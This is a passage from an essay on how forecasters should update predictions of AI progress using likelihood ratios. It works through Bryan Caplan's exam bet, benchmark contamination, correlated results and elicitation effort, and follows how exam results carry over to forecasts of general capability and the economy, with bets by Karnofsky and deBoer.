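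A fresh exam can separate the two explanations. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the model either has the ability to get A's on uncontaminated exams or doesn't, with the same 30% and 3% probabilities as before:

| Evidence | P(evidence) if fast | P(evidence) if slow | Likelihood ratio | Chance of fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An A, contamination impossible | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 71% |
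| An A, possibly contaminated | 0.36 | 0.171 | 2.1 | 34% |
| The same, then an A on a fresh exam | 0.255 | 0.0255 | 10 | 71% |
| The same, then a lower grade on a fresh exam | 0.105 | 0.1455 | 0.72 | 15% |

The second A brings the forecast back to 71%, and a lower grade would have lowered it below the original 20%. Caplan's fresh exam was a real test of his suspicion because either result was possible.

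These probabilities are invented, and in practice a forecaster has to guess them. The most important guess is usually how likely the result would be if progress were slow. If the chance of an A under slow progress were 10% instead of 3%, even an uncontaminated exam would raise the forecast only to 43%.

The same method can show what a change of mind implies. Caplan's expected mix of A's and B's, taken literally, gave Barnett an 11% chance of winning. After GPT-4's first A, Caplan raised that to 85–90%, which implies a likelihood ratio between about 46 and 73. If a contaminated exam produces an A half the time, as in the example, Caplan can't have thought contamination was more than about 4% likely. That was reasonable, since GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, a year before he set the exam.

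### What should move a forecast

If a forecaster expected a new record by a certain date and the record arrives on schedule, there is little reason to change the forecast. The result is about as likely under the forecaster's trend as under slightly faster or slower ones, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Only the part of the result that the trend did not predict should move the forecast. When both the forecast and the measurement have bell-shaped errors, the size of the move is:

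> new forecast = old forecast + *K* × (result − old forecast)
>
> *K* = *s*² / (*s*² + *m*²)

*s* is the standard deviation of the forecast and *m* is that of the measurement. Suppose a forecaster expects capability to grow by 15 points a year, with a standard deviation of 3. A new model's results imply growth of 20 points, but differences in testing give that figure a standard deviation of 4. *K* is 9/25, or 0.36, so the forecast should rise by 1.8 points, to 16.8. A forecaster who raised the forecast to 20 would treat all the measurement error as progress.

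The same result can surprise one person and not another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overestimating SWE-bench Verified scores should not much change the views of the survey's respondents as a group. But respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, so the two groups may need to revise their views differently.

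Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, has had to revise in both directions. Planned Obsolescence reports that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025 and much too pessimistic about revenue. She also predicted that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she decided this prediction was wrong after a flurry of news about AI proving theorems, but when she checked, the case was more ambiguous. Her experience is a good reason to reread the exact wording of a forecast before revising it.

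Results that share a source should count for less than independent ones. In the exam example, multiplying the likelihood ratio of 2.1 by another 10 for the fresh exam would give a forecast of 84%, which is too high because both A's came from the same ability in the same model. It is easy to make this mistake with a launch page. Suppose one reports five benchmark scores, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the scores were independent, the combined ratio would be 32 and a 20% forecast would rise to 89%. If they have a correlation of 0.5 under either hypothesis, they count as about 1.7 independent results, so the combined ratio is about 3.2 and the forecast rises only to 44%. Scores for five models from five companies would be better evidence than five scores for one model, though the models would still share many training methods.

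How much a success or failure counts also depends on the task and on how hard the tester tried to get a good result. The next table uses invented probabilities again. This time the question is whether a system can do most of a junior analyst's work, and the forecaster starts at 20%:

| Result | Probability if it can | Probability if it can't | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
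| Passes a public exam | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Succeeds at a private work task with a basic prompt | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |
| Fails the same task with a basic prompt | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 16% |
| Fails the same task after thorough elicitation | 15% | 95% | 0.16 | 4% |

Passing a public exam is weak evidence that a system can do the job, because many systems that can't do it would also pass, some by memorizing the answers. Success on a private task taken from real work is stronger evidence because it rules out most of those other explanations. Failure with a basic prompt should change a forecast little, since even a capable system would often fail. Success with that prompt should change it much more, because an incapable system would rarely succeed.

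ChatGPT's D on Caplan's midterm may have been partly due to how the questions were asked. More than half the marks came from questions that asked for "true" or "false" followed by an explanation. A reader of Bet On It pointed out that this format makes a model answer before reasoning, and suggested asking for the reasoning first. Caplan had already noticed that in two of ChatGPT's answers, part of the explanation supported the opposite verdict.

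Forecasters can set up private work tasks in advance. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how one of its staff tested AI on parts of his job and estimated when it would succeed at each on the first try, after two rounds of comments. One task was to reproduce the interactive web page for a complex economic model. Claude Code built a working version full of factual errors, and he gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027. For turning a dataset into a publishable article, he estimated a 5% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029.

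An early success at either task would be a surprise worth taking seriously. But each task is only one sample of one forecaster's work, and he judges the results himself. A company with many employees could collect hundreds of such tasks and have someone other than the forecaster grade the results.

### From the next score to the economy

An exam result can bear on the next score on the same test, on general capability, or on the economy. The effect on a forecast usually gets smaller at each step. If a result affects outcome B only by changing the chance of outcome A, then:

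> change in P(B) = change in P(A) × [P(B if A) − P(B if not A)]

The expression in square brackets is normally less than 1, so B's probability changes by less than A's. In the example above, an uncontaminated A raised the chance of fast progress on exams from 20% to 71%. Suppose that general capability has a 60% chance of rising quickly if exam scores do and a 20% chance otherwise. Suppose also that a large effect on the economy has a 30% chance if general capability rises quickly and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The forecasts change as follows:

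| Forecast | Before the A | After the A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress on exams | 20% | 71% | 51 points |
| Fast progress in general capability | 28% | 49% | 21 points |
| A large effect on the economy | 16% | 20% | 4 points |

Caplan's views changed in roughly this way. He nearly reversed his forecast for the exams. He also became much more hopeful that the next version of DALL-E would be able to illustrate his graphic novel, though an economics midterm is only indirect evidence about drawing. His view of AI's economic effects changed much less. He told The Guardian that they would be larger and come sooner than he had thought, but that his original expectations were so low that the effects could be ten times as big and still not be huge. He pointed out that telephones and electricity had taken decades to spread.

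Evidence about the economy itself doesn't need these steps. Epoch AI cites podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey results mostly support him, with revenue as a possible exception. AI companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025, which is direct evidence that customers are willing to pay for the products and should move an economic forecast more than another high exam score would. It is weaker evidence about productivity, because companies also pay for tools they are only trying out.

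### How much should exam results count?

People who extrapolate trends treat each score as a point on a line. Barnett saw AI exam answers improve from incoherent to a D and expected the improvement to continue. He appears to have written, in a comment on the page for *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, that his AI timelines "were simply too long" when he made his milestones bet. He has agreed to a clear test of his forecast for Caplan's exams, since he loses that bet if no AI gets five A's by the deadline.

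A lasting slowdown in the growth of METR's time horizons would be strong evidence against the AI Futures forecast, which extrapolates them and predicts that AI will speed up its own development. It would also be strong evidence against the forecast if horizons grew as predicted for several years but AI research did not speed up, because that would undermine the link between the scores and faster research.

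Two people can accept the same benchmark trend and still disagree about how much it reveals about progress towards AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects AGI to take several decades. Their disagreement is largely about this question. Erdil has had a similar argument with Barnett. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, whose writer had not listened to the original, reports that Barnett expected AI to transform economic growth in 10 to 15 years and Erdil in at least 30 to 35. Erdil thought that acting independently over long periods might be much harder for AI than specialized reasoning. More exam scores would do little to settle this, but reliable work on long and unfamiliar projects would be evidence against his view.

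Narayanan and Kapoor argue that exams resemble one another more than they resemble professional work. If they are right, even a perfect bar exam score should hardly change a forecast about lawyers. Controlled studies of whether lawyers handle real cases better or faster with AI would be a fair test of their position. Long time horizons at 95% or 99% reliability would meet Marcus's objection to the 50% threshold, at least for the kinds of task in METR's suite.

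Starting from base rates is sensible when there is little other evidence, but the base rate must count for less as evidence accumulates. If we read Caplan's 95% rule as a 5% chance that AI would live up to its promises, one result with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises that chance to 34%, and a second, independent result with the same ratio raises it to 84%. Caplan did change his mind about exams. Aaronson quotes him as saying that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that "GPT-4 is the wolf". In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) later accepted that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, though he still scoffs at the idea that it will wipe out humanity.

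In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan still reasons about AI's economic effects from past technologies such as electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if in any year up to 2044 the world economy is at least four times its 2024 size, or no more than half. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The bet is worthwhile for Caplan only if he thinks the combined chance of those two outcomes is below one in six. Fourfold growth over 20 years would take about 7.2% a year, so AI could have a very large effect on the economy without Caplan losing the bet.

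In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, the writer Freddie deBoer compares today's AI predictions to the wild ones scientists once made about the Human Genome Project. He says he will take extreme claims seriously only "when you can show them to me now". This is a good rule for judging what AI can already do, but it is incomplete for forecasting because people have to make some decisions before the effects arrive. DeBoer's own wager is a prediction about 2029.

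DeBoer's wager does specify what would prove him wrong. *zeshen's Shortform* lists several conditions that must all hold on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win. They include that American unemployment is no higher than 18%, that no official occupational category has lost half its jobs, and that real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. The upper limit on GDP allows growth of more than 10% a year. zeshen would take deBoer's side on every condition except the one about occupations, since a small category could lose half its jobs fairly easily.

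DeBoer's prediction about the economy comes due only 15 days after the deadline for Barnett's bet with Caplan. An AI could get A's on all six midterms, winning Barnett his $500, and deBoer could still be right.
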